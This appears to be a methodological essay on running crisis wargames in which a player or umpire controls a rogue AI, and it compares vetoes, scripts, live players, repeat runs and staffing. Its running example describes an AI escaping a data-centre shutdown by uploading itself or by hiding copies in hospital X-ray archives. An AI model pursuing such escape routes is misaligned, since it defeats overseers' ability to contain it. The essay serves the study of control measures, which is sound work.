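Anderson and Dilegge say that a rehearsal with Van Riper's team should have been a warning, but the organisers ignored its results. A game with an AI player needs only a much smaller rehearsal. A few days before the game, the umpires can privately ask the player for the three moves most likely to end it early. Almost any player would list the public upload. The umpires can then give the AI a reason it can't do this yet, such as a cap on network traffic leaving the building, and include the cap in the player's briefing. Finding a way around the cap in turn 3 would count as good play.

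Being out of character is a poor reason to forbid an AI's action. Control told Van Riper that using nerve gas didn't fit the commander he was playing. He replied that the command's own staff had written the character, who was clearly ready to use chemical weapons if Blue invaded. Experts disagreed about a general with a written profile, so umpires can hardly claim that a superintelligence "would never do that". Limits based on the AI's bandwidth, money and access are easier to defend because other people can check them.

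Control's reasons for the ban on chemical weapons also changed. It first cited the commander's character, and three days later it said that a proper response would involve information too secret for the exercise. At the briefing, Kernan cited the aircraft. All three reasons may have been true, but a player who hears a new reason each time will stop believing any of them.

Anderson and Dilegge would bar people whose concept is being tested from running the game or analysing it. If a ministry tests its own plan for shutting down data centres, for example, the plan's author can brief the committee but shouldn't decide whether the AI player may exploit a weakness in the plan.

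### Vetoes that players can trust

A veto is an umpire's refusal to let the AI player attempt something that the AI's powers allow. Umpires should never disguise a veto as a ruling that the attempt failed. If they veto an upload but say that it failed, the committee will credit the company's security with a success it didn't have.

Before play, the umpires tell everyone who can veto an AI action and on what grounds, for example that it would end the game before the committee has faced its main decision. Kernan said he wished he hadn't used the words "free play". If he had said that Red could plan freely but that control would block anything that threatened the landings, Van Riper could have decided whether to take the job on those terms. Sullivan, who treats the exercise as a failure of buy-in, would also want the organisers to agree in advance that the opponent may expose a real weakness.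 A committee that knows the AI can't win early may take risks it would otherwise avoid, but the umpires can limit this by not saying in which turn the protection ends.

**Recording each use.** Van Riper's list is a good model for the log, although he had to compile it himself. An entry for the data-centre game might read: "On turn 1, the AI ordered an upload to a public site. We refused because it would have removed the hospital decision. The player copied the AI to the hosting company instead. Without the veto, we think the upload would have worked five times in six, and no shutdown would have helped afterwards. The veto affects any claim that the committee contained the AI." The AI player should be able to add a line of disagreement. The umpires should also give the refusal to the player in person, because Red no longer had a single commander once Van Riper's chief of staff was receiving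 orders that conflicted with Van Riper's.

Organisers should report the result of the unlimited game separately. According to Anderson and Dilegge, control promised Red that the analysis would mention the earlier runs, and then broke the promise. Zenko says that the official report did describe how Red had caught Blue off guard, but the public couldn't read it for years. For the data-centre game, two sentences are enough: "With no limits, the AI published itself in turn 1 and the committee had no answer. With publication ruled out, the committee cut the power in turn 2 and contained it." Someone who read only the second sentence would be misled. If nobody played out the forbidden move, the organisers should say that its result is the umpires' estimate.

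These rules work for an occasional veto. An umpire who vetoes an order every turn is in effect writing a script, and should tell the players that the rest of the session will be scripted.

### Five mixed designs

A designer can avoid most vetoes by deciding before play where the AI player is free to choose and where not.

The designer can limit a live AI player to an approved list of a dozen or so actions, such as copying itself, renting servers or writing to an official under a false name. Each turn, the player picks one or two and states the target and purpose of each. The umpires remove moves that would end the game beforehand and can prepare odds for the rest. Both sides' lists need to meet the same standard of evidence. In Millennium Challenge, Red had to document every capability it wanted. According to Van Riper's report, Blue fired 67 more missile interceptors than it could have owned,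 even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. An AI game would repeat that mistake if the AI player had to justify every power while the committee was given, without justification, a scanner that finds every hidden copy.

**The AI's player can sit with the umpires.** This player knows the purpose of the session and the planned injects, and steers the AI so that the committee faces the intended decision under pressure. Cash described a similar arrangement at the US Army's National Training Center, where soldiers in the opposing force act freely but their commander is "a condition set", part of the test that trainers arrange for the visiting unit. The umpires rarely need to veto such a player's moves. But the player shares the umpires' aims and so is hardly an independent opponent, and the organisers can't treat the AI's restraint as a finding.

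Language models now sometimes play the adversary too. ChatGPT did so in George Mason University's exercise of November 2025, and participants found that the pressure it applied sometimes seemed predetermined. NSI advises that the umpire be able to see such a system's stated objective throughout.

**A scripted opening followed by live play.** Every group gets the same first turns, and then a player takes over the AI. The player has to read the opening before making plans. Van Riper's strategy included mines and missile attacks on Blue's ships as they approached the Gulf, but the exercise skipped the 17 days of the approach and began with the ships already in place.

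**One live AI among several scripted ones.** A live player controls the company's AI, while a rival's AI and some customers' copies follow short scripts. The committee doesn't know which AIs are scripted. A scripted AI can't negotiate, so an umpire has to improvise if the live player offers it a deal. The umpires also need to rule on what the scripted AIs achieve. Red had terrorist groups with aims of their own, but Van Riper's report says most of their attacks had no measurable effect on Blue because control never worked out the results.

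Organisers can turn a live game into a script by recording each of the AI player's orders, with what the AI knew at the time, and later giving the same actions to new groups. Some actions won't fit the new game. If Van Riper's strike were scripted for a new Blue commander who had sent no ultimatum, Red would be attacking without its original reason. The scriptwriter should therefore mark which committee order each recorded action answered, and use that action only if the new committee does something similar. Organisers will be tempted to script their most dramatic session, which may also be their least typical.

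| Design | Adaptiveness | Surprise | Reproducibility | Workload | Player learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Responds every turn, but only with listed actions | Comes from timing and combinations, not new ideas | The list and odds repeat; the choices don't | More writing beforehand, faster rulings | Practice against an opponent, limited to moves the designer foresaw |
| Player with the umpires | High, though bent towards the planned decision | Well timed, but never a surprise to the umpires | Low | One extra person on the staff, few vetoes | Good practice in one decision, weak evidence about an opponent |
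| Scripted opening, then live | None at first, full later | A written twist early, an opponent's choices later | High until the handover, low afterwards | A short script and a briefed player | The same first decision for all, then its consequences |
| One live AI among scripted ones | Full for one AI, little for the others | Players must work out which AI is reacting to them | The scripted AIs repeat | One player and several short scripts | Practice in telling AIs apart, though the scripted ones may seem stupid |
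| Recorded game as script | Only where the author adds branches | A real player's ideas, until word gets round | High | A full live session, then editing | A human strategy to study, with little power to change it |

### A scripted opening in the data-centre game

Suppose the designer scripts turns 1 and 2, up to the telephone call about the hospital's slow records, so that every group hears the same words. From turn 3, a player controls the AI. This player watches the clock in another room, has read the opening, and knows that a copy of the AI is on the computers that host the records.

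One committee gives the hospital six hours to move its records before the power goes off. The hosting company warns its customers by e-mail, and the umpires pass the e-mail to the AI player, who is now free to act. The designer expected the AI to flee over the network, but the player sees that hospital staff are about to carry disks out of the building and writes, "Hide a copy among the archived X-rays, so that it leaves with the records. Send nothing over the network."

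The umpires check the AI's powers and confirm that it can write to those disks. The copy is large enough that the engineers might ask why the archive has grown, but the die roll favors the AI. In turn 4, the committee hears that the power is off, that no patient was harmed, and that the hospital had to send out for extra disks, but nobody asks about the disks. Cutting the power at once would have put patients at risk, but it would also have left the AI no time to make the copy.

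The organisers can compare this committee's decision in turn 2 with every other group's, because the AI had done the same things to all of them. The escape among the X-rays happened only once, but it exposes a flaw in the plan to move the records, and the next author can write the escape into a script.

The handover is the weak point of this design, because the player inherits the AI's earlier choices and may find some of them foolish. Here the player might ask why an AI able to hide on disks spent turn 2 slowing down a hospital's computers and drawing attention to itself. The designer should invite such questions before the session, in time to write a reason into the opening, for example that the AI needed the computing power to finish copying itself.

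## Repeating the game and comparing its results

The AI escaped among the hospital's X-rays in a single session, with one committee and one AI player. A ministry reading about it will want to know whether it would happen again. The organisers can run the game a second time to find out, but they first have to decide what to keep the same.

### Actions, decision rules and outcomes

Umpires could repeat the AI's actions in every session by following a script, such as one in which the AI copies itself to a hospital's computers in turn 2.

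They could instead repeat the AI's decision rule, which is how it chooses what to do based on what it knows. The dice table for the copy at the backup site is such a rule, because its odds depend only on whether the AI had warning of the shutdown. Two committees facing the same AI can see quite different behaviour, because one sent an e-mail and the other sent officials to the door, or because the die fell differently.

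The same scripted action can mean different things in different runs of a game. Suppose the script makes the AI flee in turn 3. If the committee has announced its plan, the AI seems to have read the announcement, but if the committee has kept the plan secret, the AI seems to have been lucky or to have learned of the plan from a leak.

A player who is free to choose actions may still repeat them. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes Napoleonic wargames in which the language model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the game. Because the model was reproducing history, its moves were as repeatable as a script's and responded to the game about as little.

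| Method | Do the AI's actions repeat? | Does its decision rule repeat? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Yes, word for word | It has none, since the AI ignores what players do |
| Branching script | Yes, for committees that give the same orders | Yes |
| Table with dice | Sometimes | Yes, including the odds |
| Improvised AI | Rarely | Only if the umpire reasons the same way each time |
| Live AI player | Rarely | The aims and powers do, but the player's judgement may not |

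No method guarantees that a second session will end like the first, for example with the committee cutting the power, because different people sit on each committee. A guarantee wouldn't help organisers anyway, because they would learn nothing from a repeat whose outcome was certain.

### Small changes between RAND's four runs

Robot Insurgency should be easy to repeat because its AI follows a script. But Smith and colleagues mention in a footnote that they made small changes to the scenario and to the courses of action they offered players, using lessons from earlier runs to sharpen the discussion. The footnote doesn't list these changes, and they make the runs harder to compare. If the fourth group raises a point that the first group missed, the cause could be the people or the new wording.

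The groups also differed greatly. Ten of the 14 people in the first run were senior analysts, and nine of the 12 in the third were junior analysts. The fourth run had 11 current or former officials and no analysts. Comparing the third run with the fourth therefore means comparing mostly junior analysts with officials, and possibly an earlier version of the game with a later one.

The questions also varied between runs. In some, the facilitator added a question that asked players to work backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it. In two of the four runs, players raised worries about security and civil rights when they discussed off-switches in this part of the exercise. That count may understate how common the worries were, since a group that skipped the question had less reason to raise them.

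In all four runs, participants doubted that the government could shut down its software-controlled machines on a large scale. How strong is that evidence? Suppose a share *p* of all such committees would have the same doubt. The chance that four in a row have it is *p*⁴. The lowest rate that fits the result comfortably is the one at which four out of four would happen only 5% of the time:

*p*⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

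Statisticians call this a one-sided 95% lower bound. Four unanimous runs are compatible with a true rate of 47%, in which case slightly more than half of all committees wouldn't share the doubt. The organisers would need 14 unanimous runs to raise the bound to 80%, and 29 to raise it to 90%.

The calculation also overstates the strength of the evidence, because it assumes that every run used the same game and that the committees were independent, random draws from the people the organisers want to describe. RAND recruited some participants through other people's recommendations. The calculation further assumes that the analysts chose the finding before they saw the results, but RAND's analysts identified the important issues from observing the sessions and reading the notes afterwards. With enough themes to choose from, some will appear in every run by chance. If 20 themes each came up in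 47% of committees, on average one would appear in all four runs.

A theme that appeared in two of the four runs, such as public reaction, is even harder to interpret. The usual two-sided 95% interval for its true rate is about 7% to 93%, so nobody can conclude from these runs that officials care less about the public than about shutdowns.

Smith and colleagues present the exercise as a way to find out which questions matter, and leave judgments about the best policies until they have enough runs of one scenario to look for trends. Improving the scenario between sessions does little harm to that purpose. Organisers who want to count results later should stop editing the scenario first, or at least number its versions and report which one each group saw.

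### Different umpires and missing records in Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, but that game's umpires improvise much more than RAND's facilitator does. The three facilitators used different methods to decide how safe an advanced AI system was and what it took to nationalise a company. If one facilitator gives a system built in a hurry a 30% chance of being safe and another gives it 60%, the second will narrate fewer disasters even when their players are equally reckless. Anyone comparing their games may then attribute the difference to the players.

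Combining all the games doesn't solve this, because the overall rate of disasters would depend on how many games each facilitator ran (20, 19 and 15, with some shared) and which groups each happened to get. The games had between four and 60 players and took place both online and in person. The facilitators noticed that people in the same room were more engaged and more inventive, though they didn't think this directly affected the stories. They did leave out later games that used a new chart of policies, so that large rule change doesn't affect the comparison.

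Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that the three facilitators regularly exchanged lessons, so their reflections aren't independent. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Before collecting the reflections, a fourth researcher who hadn't run any of the games gave each facilitator only the records of their own sessions. This kept the final recollections somewhat separate, but the facilitators had already been talking to each other for four years.

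Records of the games are sparse. After each game, the facilitators were supposed to fill in a form covering changes to the format, the story at each stage and how strongly 11 themes had featured. They completed it for 17 of the 43 games (40%). They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games, but otherwise had to rely on memory.

Suppose that 12 of the 17 forms mention a broken treaty. The true figure for all 43 games could then be anywhere from 28% (12 games), if none of the other 26 had one, to 88% (38 games), if all of them did. The forms would narrow this range if they were a random sample, but the facilitators may have been more likely to write up dramatic games. The article's statements that something happened in most games are therefore best read as the judgement of three experienced people, not as counts.

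### How many runs a comparison needs

RAND is considering new runs of Robot Insurgency in which players can quickly analyse the attack and trace who is behind it. Finding out what difference this makes takes more sessions than organisers may expect.

In the data-centre game, the organisers could give half the committees a tool that traces the AI, and measure how many hours of story time pass between the first warning and the order to cut the power. By convention, researchers plan for 80% power at the 5% level. This means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is as large as they expect, and a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none. The number of runs is then roughly:

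runs per condition ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × total variance ÷ difference² ≈ 15.7 × total variance ÷ difference²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and the 2 from estimating an average for each condition. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the results are.

Suppose that committees with the same AI have a standard deviation of three hours, and that the tool saves three hours. If three hours is the unit, the variance and the difference both equal 1. The organisers then need 15.7 runs per condition, which rounds up to 16, for a total of 32 sessions.

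Using a different live AI player in each session would add variance, because some are bold and alarm the committee early while others hide for two turns. If this adds as much variance as the committees do, the total variance is 2 and the number of runs needed per condition doubles to 31.4, which rounds up to 32. With twelve people on each committee, the organisers would have to recruit 768 players instead of 384.

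These figures assume that the runs are independent, that results are about equally spread in both conditions and roughly follow a bell curve, and that the AI player's influence simply adds to the committee's. They also treat the variance as known, and estimating it from the data adds about one run per condition. The size of the difference matters most. If the tool saves an hour and a half instead of three hours, the organisers need four times as many runs.

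Few organisers can do this, so most should be careful about concluding that something made no difference. With four runs per condition and a variance of 1, the formula gives a reasonable chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 2 units (six hours) or larger. *Algorithmic Stability* reports on crisis games that CSIS, a Washington think tank, designed as a randomised trial in 2023. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and the amount of AI a rival power used had no observable effect on their strategy. The value of this result depends on how small an effect the games could have detected.

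The formula also needs a different AI player in each run, or at least a good mixture of players. If one person plays the AI in every session with the tool and another in every session without it, the organisers can't separate the tool's effect from the player's, however many sessions they run. *Clinical Recognition, Safe Triage, and Pharmacovigilance Reporting Readiness*, a 2026 study that sent actors into Jordanian pharmacies as patients, had a similar problem. It gave each scenario its own two actors, so the researchers couldn't treat actor and scenario as separate factors in the usual way.

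### Getting by with fewer runs

The organisers can use the same AI player in every run. This removes the variance between AI players and brings the requirement back to 16 runs per condition. However, that person must be available for every run, and the finding may hold only for the AI as that person plays it. League and Dawson make the same point about repeating a game with one language model, which they compare to weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Repeating the measurement makes the result more precise but does not remove the error. The player will also improve with practice, so the organisers should alternate the two conditions instead of running all of one first.

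Pairing the games avoids the first of these problems. Each AI player plays twice, against two similar committees, once with the tracing tool and once without, and the organisers compare that player's two sessions. A bold player is bold in both, so the boldness cancels out. This means 16 pairs are enough, whereas using different players in each condition would have needed 32 runs per condition. The result reflects 16 people's ideas of how the AI would behave. Half the players should start with the tool and half without it, since they will all have more practice the second time.

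Differences in players' styles undermine pairing only if style matters more in one condition than in the other, as it might if the tool catches bold AIs and misses patient ones. The same committee also can't easily play both games of a pair, because in the second game it would know where the AI hides.

A written decision rule for the AI takes an evening or two to prepare before the first session. It removes the differences between people playing the AI, but the dice still vary. The organisers can roll the dice in advance and use the same list of numbers in every session, so that two committees that do the same things also have the same luck. However, any mistakes in the rule also repeat in every session. For example, if the rule never lets the AI bribe anybody, the sessions won't show how committees handle bribery, however many are run.

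Choosing an earlier result to measure takes almost no extra effort. In Intelligence Rising, a dice roll usually settles the ending, so two teams that made the same choice can end differently, one in safety and the other in catastrophe. Organisers can prevent that luck from affecting their comparison by measuring the decision made before the roll. In the data-centre game, they would record when the committee ordered the power off and leave aside whether the technician obeyed.

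Comparing repeated games requires full logs. Besides the umpires' usual entries on the AI's actions and their rulings, somebody needs to record the version of the scenario, who played the AI and any changes made on the day. This requires a notetaker who does nothing else during play, and a rule that nobody leaves before the form is complete. Organisers can then use the logs to identify differences between games, though not to remove them.

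### Whether a live role can be standardised

In many medical school examinations, candidates interview a "standardised patient", an actor who portrays an illness from a written brief. If the actor gives one candidate an extra hint, the examination isn't fair. *Actor feedback and rigorous monitoring* explains that researchers who use such actors to test whether a new method changes doctors' behaviour need consistent performances. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the method or the acting made the difference. An organiser comparing two versions of a crisis game with live AI players has the same problem.

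Baig, Beran and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients*, studied an examination in Alberta for 142 doctors who had trained abroad. Four groups of candidates took the examination in parallel, so each role needed four actors. Physicians watched videos of six encounters per actor and compared them with the brief. Baig and colleagues report that between 42% and 89% of the portrayal was accurate, depending on the role and the actor. They contrast this with the 93.4% accuracy Robyn Tamblyn found in earlier work.

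But the lowest figures, from the role of a woman worried about her father's memory, are misleading. The total counts every "yes" as accurate, but five of its nine items ask whether the actor volunteered information, which the script told actors not to do. An actor who followed the script perfectly would have scored 24 out of 54.

The individual items are more useful. The brief for this role asks the actor to cry once or twice during a silence, and all four actors did so in every encounter. But when the candidate asked about the father's memory, two actors had suitable facial expressions in all six of their encounters, a third in five, and the fourth in none. Across the four roles, the actors' words mostly matched, but their facial expressions often differed. Each actor's performance changed little during the day, although Tamblyn had found that accuracy rose and then fell.

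For a crisis game, this suggests that one AI player who returns for each run will vary less than several players with the same brief. It also suggests that an AI player is easier to standardise in one respect, because a player whose AI communicates in writing doesn't have to get facial expressions right.

More recent evidence is mixed. Schnabel, Bauer and colleagues, in *Simulated patients' role-portrayal in the clinical skills part*, judged the acting in the Swiss licensing examination of the highest quality and found that it improved from one year's candidates to the next. But pharmacy students in *The utilization of simulated patients for teaching and learning* complained about different actors playing the same case. One recalled that half her group thought a case of Parkinson's disease was obvious from the tremor, while the other half couldn't identify it because their actor hadn't shown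 one. The equivalent in the data-centre game would be an AI player who leaves unusual traffic for one committee to find and nothing for the next.

Actors need practice to play a role consistently. In *The social and behavioral influences (SBI) study*, a trial on cancer pain treatment, each actor trained for 50 hours. They learned a detailed script of questions that doctors were likely to ask, and monitors checked throughout that they kept to at least 90% of the role. The Jordanian study used only an eight-hour workshop, followed by rehearsals and 36 recorded test encounters.

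So a live role can be standardised, but these actors had an easier task than an AI player, because a patient doesn't try to defeat the doctor and trainers can predict most of what a doctor will ask. An AI player with set answers to every likely order from the committee would in effect be reciting a branching script, and the organisers would lose the independent opponent they wanted.

A sensible compromise is to standardise the parts of the role that don't require strategy, such as the AI's aims, its powers, what it says when someone first makes contact and which secrets it never reveals. The player can rehearse these for an afternoon with someone playing the committee. After each session, a second person scores the written orders on whether each one served the AI's stated aim and used only powers it had. The choice of strategy still varies, so the organisers have to plan enough runs to account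 for it.

### Exploration or experiment

Many wargamers would say that this arithmetic misses the point of a game. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that a wargame's value lies in how and why people decide as well as what they decide, particularly if the game is played only once or twice. They want to learn, for example, which intelligence players ignore and whether being in a team makes people more aggressive. Much of this emerges in the debrief, and a table of results from 32 sessions would omit most of it.

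A single session with one escape among the X-rays is enough to expose the flaw in the plan to move the records, provided the umpire's ruling was realistic. Repeating the game matters for estimating how often committees would make the mistake, or for finding out whether a new procedure would prevent it.

Some of the variation that spoils an experiment helps exploration. Smith and colleagues sought participants from different backgrounds because they expected different people to notice different problems. An experimenter would instead want the groups to be as alike as possible, or assign people to them at random.

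League and Dawson, by contrast, complain that wargames are usually run only a few times with uncontrolled variables, which would be unacceptable in other sciences. Their own trial shows how results can differ between studies and between versions of the same game. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had found that language models playing nuclear powers used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. In League and Dawson's first two versions, the models found ways to avoid war. In a third, the designers told one side to settle a border dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were launched.

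The few runs of each version suggest that a player's stated goal causes the escalation, but far more runs are needed to establish this. Unlike Payne's, the trial also let models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson therefore propose a few hundred runs with one fixed version of a model, varying the goals and the form of the moves separately.

Panda and Reddie had argued earlier in the year that games between language models are evidence about language models, not about people in a crisis. League and Dawson largely agree, but think the models are worth studying too. In a game about a dangerous AI, a fixed version of a model playing the AI would follow a far more repeatable decision rule than a human player could. But it would still be a particular model playing a character, with whatever bias it has, and the people on the committee would still vary.

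Experiments can also use human players. *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) describes the International Crisis Wargame, which was designed to test whether cyber weapons make nuclear war more likely. Teams represent the cabinet of "Our State" in a crisis with "Other State". Each team is randomly assigned to learn that it can break into the rival's nuclear command system, that its own system is vulnerable, both, or neither. The facilitator reads from a script and may not add anything. Each team writes a plan and ticks the actions it would take, and nobody adjudicates the results.

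Schneider's *International Crisis Stability War Game*, the archive record of the series, lists 580 players in 115 teams. If the teams were spread evenly, each of the four conditions had about 29, enough by the formula above to detect a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation between any two conditions. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used the game to test three hypotheses about new technology and nuclear stability. Four sessions would have been too few to do this.

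The design gave up a great deal to make its results comparable. Teams face a more dangerous version of the crisis in the second half, regardless of what they did in the first. Schechter and colleagues accept that this limits the game to a narrow question about immediate responses and leaves out how a crisis escalates. They also say that games can be more or less experimental, and that a designer could add moves, opponents and adjudication to the basic model.

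The loss would be greater in a game about a dangerous AI. An experiment of this kind could reliably test whether committees cut the power sooner when they know that the AI reads their e-mail, but it couldn't show whether cutting the power works against an AI that reacts. To test that, the organisers need an AI that responds to each committee, but then the sessions diverge after the first order.

Panda and Reddie recognise that organisers design some games to be played many times, so their position is closer to League and Dawson's than the papers' titles suggest. They would disagree about what to do with a striking result from a single session. League and Dawson would treat it as a hypothesis and run another 30 sessions, while Panda and Reddie would spend longer in the debrief, asking the committee why nobody looked at the disks. For the X-ray escape, the debrief should come first, because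 it takes an hour and the committee's answer may show which version of the game is worth repeating.

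## Counting staff, time and preparation

Another 30 sessions of the data-centre game would take 30 afternoons of a committee's time, and somebody would have to run the AI in each session. The method determines how much work running the AI takes and when it has to be done.

Umpires who script the AI's actions do most of the work before the first session, while those who improvise do it during play, when they also have to rule on the committee's orders. With a live AI player, the umpires don't have to invent what the AI does, but they still have to brief the player, carry messages and rule on the AI's orders.

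The player's own preparation can be short. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler calls the dice roll that began his role easy. It is harder to ensure that one particular person turns up. Smith and colleagues report that RAND scheduled Robot Insurgency only for dates when it was confident of getting at least ten participants. A committee of ten can cover for a sick member, but if the AI player is ill, an umpire has to improvise the AI at an hour's notice.

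Some preparation is necessary whoever controls the AI. Before running a three-hour game for 19 people, Sentient Futures ran the AI Futures Project's exercise once unchanged to learn how it worked, tried its own animal-welfare scenario at another event, and revised that scenario again. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that full-scale wargames, which last several days, need from months to more than a year of planning, and often many umpires and notetakers.

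### Four games compared

| Game | Who controls the AI | Length | Players | Staff during play | Preparation by players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | A script | 2 hours | 10 to 16 | Facilitator, expert briefer, at least one notetaker | None |
| Intelligence Rising | The umpire | About 4.6 hours on average | Usually 8 to 12 | Usually one umpire, sometimes more | Varies; most groups included people who knew the field |
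| AI Futures exercise | A live player | 3 to 4 hours in one listing, over 6 in one player's memory | About 12 in Adler's session | One umpire | Background reading, recommended in one listing |
| *The Endgame* | A live team of three | About 1.5 hours, by one participant's account | About 40 | One umpire | Not recorded |

The average for Intelligence Rising comes from Gruetzemacher and colleagues' total of almost 200 hours over 43 games. CSER gives about four hours for a standard session, including introductions and summaries. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) gives four to five hours and mentions an abbreviated version. The shorter figure for the AI Futures exercise comes from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, and the longer one comes from a player who had also attended *The Endgame*.

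The games differ in too many other ways for the table to show how much time each way of controlling the AI takes. *The Endgame* and the AI Futures exercise both have live AI players, but one lasted about an hour and a half and the other can take an afternoon. In Robot Insurgency, players never find out whether the actions they recommend work, so the facilitator has few results to settle.

A game's purpose also affects its staffing. The scripted game has the most staff per player, at least three for ten to sixteen people. RAND wants a record of participants' concerns, so it needs a note-taker, and an expert answers questions about the crisis. Intelligence Rising is mainly for teaching and usually needs only one umpire. Its three facilitators' individual game counts add up to 54 across 43 games, so at most 11 games had more than one of them.

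### The umpire's time in one turn

A rough time budget separates the AI's controller from these other differences. Suppose the twelve players in the data-centre game fill ten roles, with two people sharing in two of them. Each role submits two actions a turn, and one umpire needs a minute and a half to rule on each:

10 roles × 2 actions × 1.5 minutes = 30 minutes

A live AI player who submits four actions adds four rulings, which take 6 minutes. An umpire who improvises the AI's actions spends the same 6 minutes on rulings plus 3 minutes inventing each action, for a total of 18 minutes. A scripted AI might add 2 minutes, for choosing the right text and handing it out. But if the committee does something the script doesn't cover, the umpire has to improvise, and each action takes 4.5 minutes to invent and rule on.

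Secret messages add to the umpire's work. Suppose six pass between the AI and the human players each turn. With a live AI player, the umpire spends about a minute on each, checking that the AI could have sent or received it and delivering it without revealing the sender. An umpire who improvises the AI also has to write the AI's messages, which might take 2 minutes a message. The last row of the table adds a second AI that is as active as the first.

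| Umpire's minutes per turn | Scripted AI | Live AI player | Improvised AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI with four actions | 32 | 36 | 48 |
| The same AI, with six secret messages | 32 | 42 | 60 |
| Two such AIs | 34 | 54 | 90 |

The scripted AI looks cheap here partly because it does less. Its messages go out as written, and nobody answers if the committee replies.

These differences can change how much of the story a session covers. A four-hour session with an hour for the briefing and debrief has 180 minutes of play. If players need 20 minutes to discuss each turn and then wait for the umpire, a turn with one live AI and no secret messages takes 56 minutes, so three turns fit. With an improvised AI, a turn takes 68 minutes, and the third would end 24 minutes late. The organisers would have to drop that turn. In the data-centre game, play would then stop before anyone learned whether the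 AI had got out of the building.

The minute and a half per ruling is a guess, and the estimates above all depend on it. Ruling on an order to telephone the hospital takes a few seconds, while an order to seize a foreign company's servers might take five minutes and some debate. Real games also use fewer rulings than the budget assumes. In the AI Futures exercise, a turn lasts about 30 minutes, which 20 rulings of this length would fill, and the umpire rules only on contested actions. Intelligence Rising has four teams with two policy actions each, so it needs eight such rulings a turn, or 12 minutes at the same speed, plus time for any rulings on research.

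*The Endgame* had neither restriction. If its 40 or so players formed about 13 factions of three, and each faction took two actions, the rulings would have taken 39 minutes a round. With three rounds in an hour and a half, each round had only 30 minutes, including time for deals. So it isn't surprising that a participant found the umpire too rushed to judge creative strategies.

### Spreading the cost of a script

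When players have to wait for the umpire during play, each minute uses their time as well as the umpire's. Writing a script beforehand takes one author some evenings, but it saves the whole group time at every session.

Suppose the script for the data-centre game takes 40 hours to write and test. Compared with an improvised AI, it saves 16 minutes a turn (48 minus 32), or 48 minutes over three turns. For twelve players and an umpire, that is 13 × 48 minutes, or 10.4 hours of people's time per session. If the game runs only once, the script takes about 30 hours more to prepare than it saves. By the end of the fourth session, the total time saved exceeds the preparation time.

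The comparison with a live AI player gives a similar result. A script saves only 4 minutes a turn, or 2.6 person-hours per session. It also saves the AI player's four-hour afternoon and an hour's briefing for both the player and an umpire, which brings the total to 8.6 person-hours. By the fifth session, the script has made up for the time spent preparing it. If the AI player would have come anyway as a member of the committee, the script saves less per session and takes longer to make up that time.

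These sums count all waiting as wasted time, but players use some of it to negotiate. They also count an author's hour the same as a minister's, though a ministry might value the two very differently.

RAND's series is large enough for this to matter. Girven counted 52 sessions by October 2025, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, an average of about 13 players in each two-hour session. The work of writing one script can't be spread over all 52 sessions, because they covered nine scenarios and each scenario needs its own script. The scenarios averaged just under six sessions each, and Robot Insurgency had four. On the invented figures above, four sessions would barely save enough work to make up for writing the script.

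The work of designing the format is spread over all 52, and a facilitator who has learned to run one scenario has little to learn for the next. The series has continued to grow. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on another of its scenarios in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total at hundreds of simulations.

One person playing the AI live in all 52 of RAND's two-hour sessions would have to spend 104 hours just playing, or RAND would have to find and brief several people. Improvised games instead face a shortage of umpires. Intelligence Rising's three facilitators recruited new colleagues through their own professional networks, and their team has grown since 2023. Written rules that less expert umpires can apply also ease the shortage, but they bring back some of the work of preparing the AI's part in advance.

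Unlike RAND, an organiser who plans one session for one ministry will probably never use a script enough to justify 40 hours of writing. The sensible choice is a live AI player if a good one is available, or a short table of AI actions if not. Someone who needs dozens of sessions for a comparison can justify far more writing.

### Signs of overload

An umpire is falling behind if the time between the last order coming in and the last report going out grows, for example from 25 minutes in turn 1 to 45 in turn 3. This is the easiest sign to measure. Players usually start more projects as a game goes on, and old ones still need attention, so the delay rarely shrinks by itself.

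Rulings also get shorter and more generous. A tired umpire with no time to think about an order tends to allow it, because a refusal needs a reason and may start an argument. The log then shows a run of successes with no notes beside them.

An improvised AI is especially likely to be played badly when the umpire is overloaded. The committee will complain if nobody rules on its orders, but no player complains when the AI does something lazy. An umpire with 18 minutes of AI work and 5 minutes left will probably repeat last turn's action or pick something dramatic that needs no explanation, so the AI seems stupid or reckless to the players because the umpire ran out of time. A live AI player keeps thinking while the umpire is busy, so overload delays the AI's results but does less harm to its plans.

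Umpires can easily lose track of private messages and conversations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found it harder to follow the state of the world in online games, with many video chats and private messages going on at once, than when everyone was in the same building. In their game, if teams agree to slow down AI development, the umpire may work out how easy it would be to cheat and then ask each team in secret whether it will keep its word. These four conversations tend to come late in the game, when the umpire has most to keep track of. In the data-centre game, losing track would usually mean delivering a message a turn late, so that the AI's offer to the chief executive, for example, reached him after his arrest.

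### Reducing the load

Any of three changes cuts the improvised AI's turn from 48 minutes to 33, but each has a drawback. The umpire can allow one action per role instead of two, which forces players to decide what matters most but also makes them drop small precautions, such as warning the hospital. The designer can merge the ten roles into five teams with two actions each, which leaves fewer people free to act on their own. Or the umpire can rule only on contested actions and let the rest succeed, which saves the same 15 minutes if half are uncontested, though an AI may benefit from orders that nobody thought to question.

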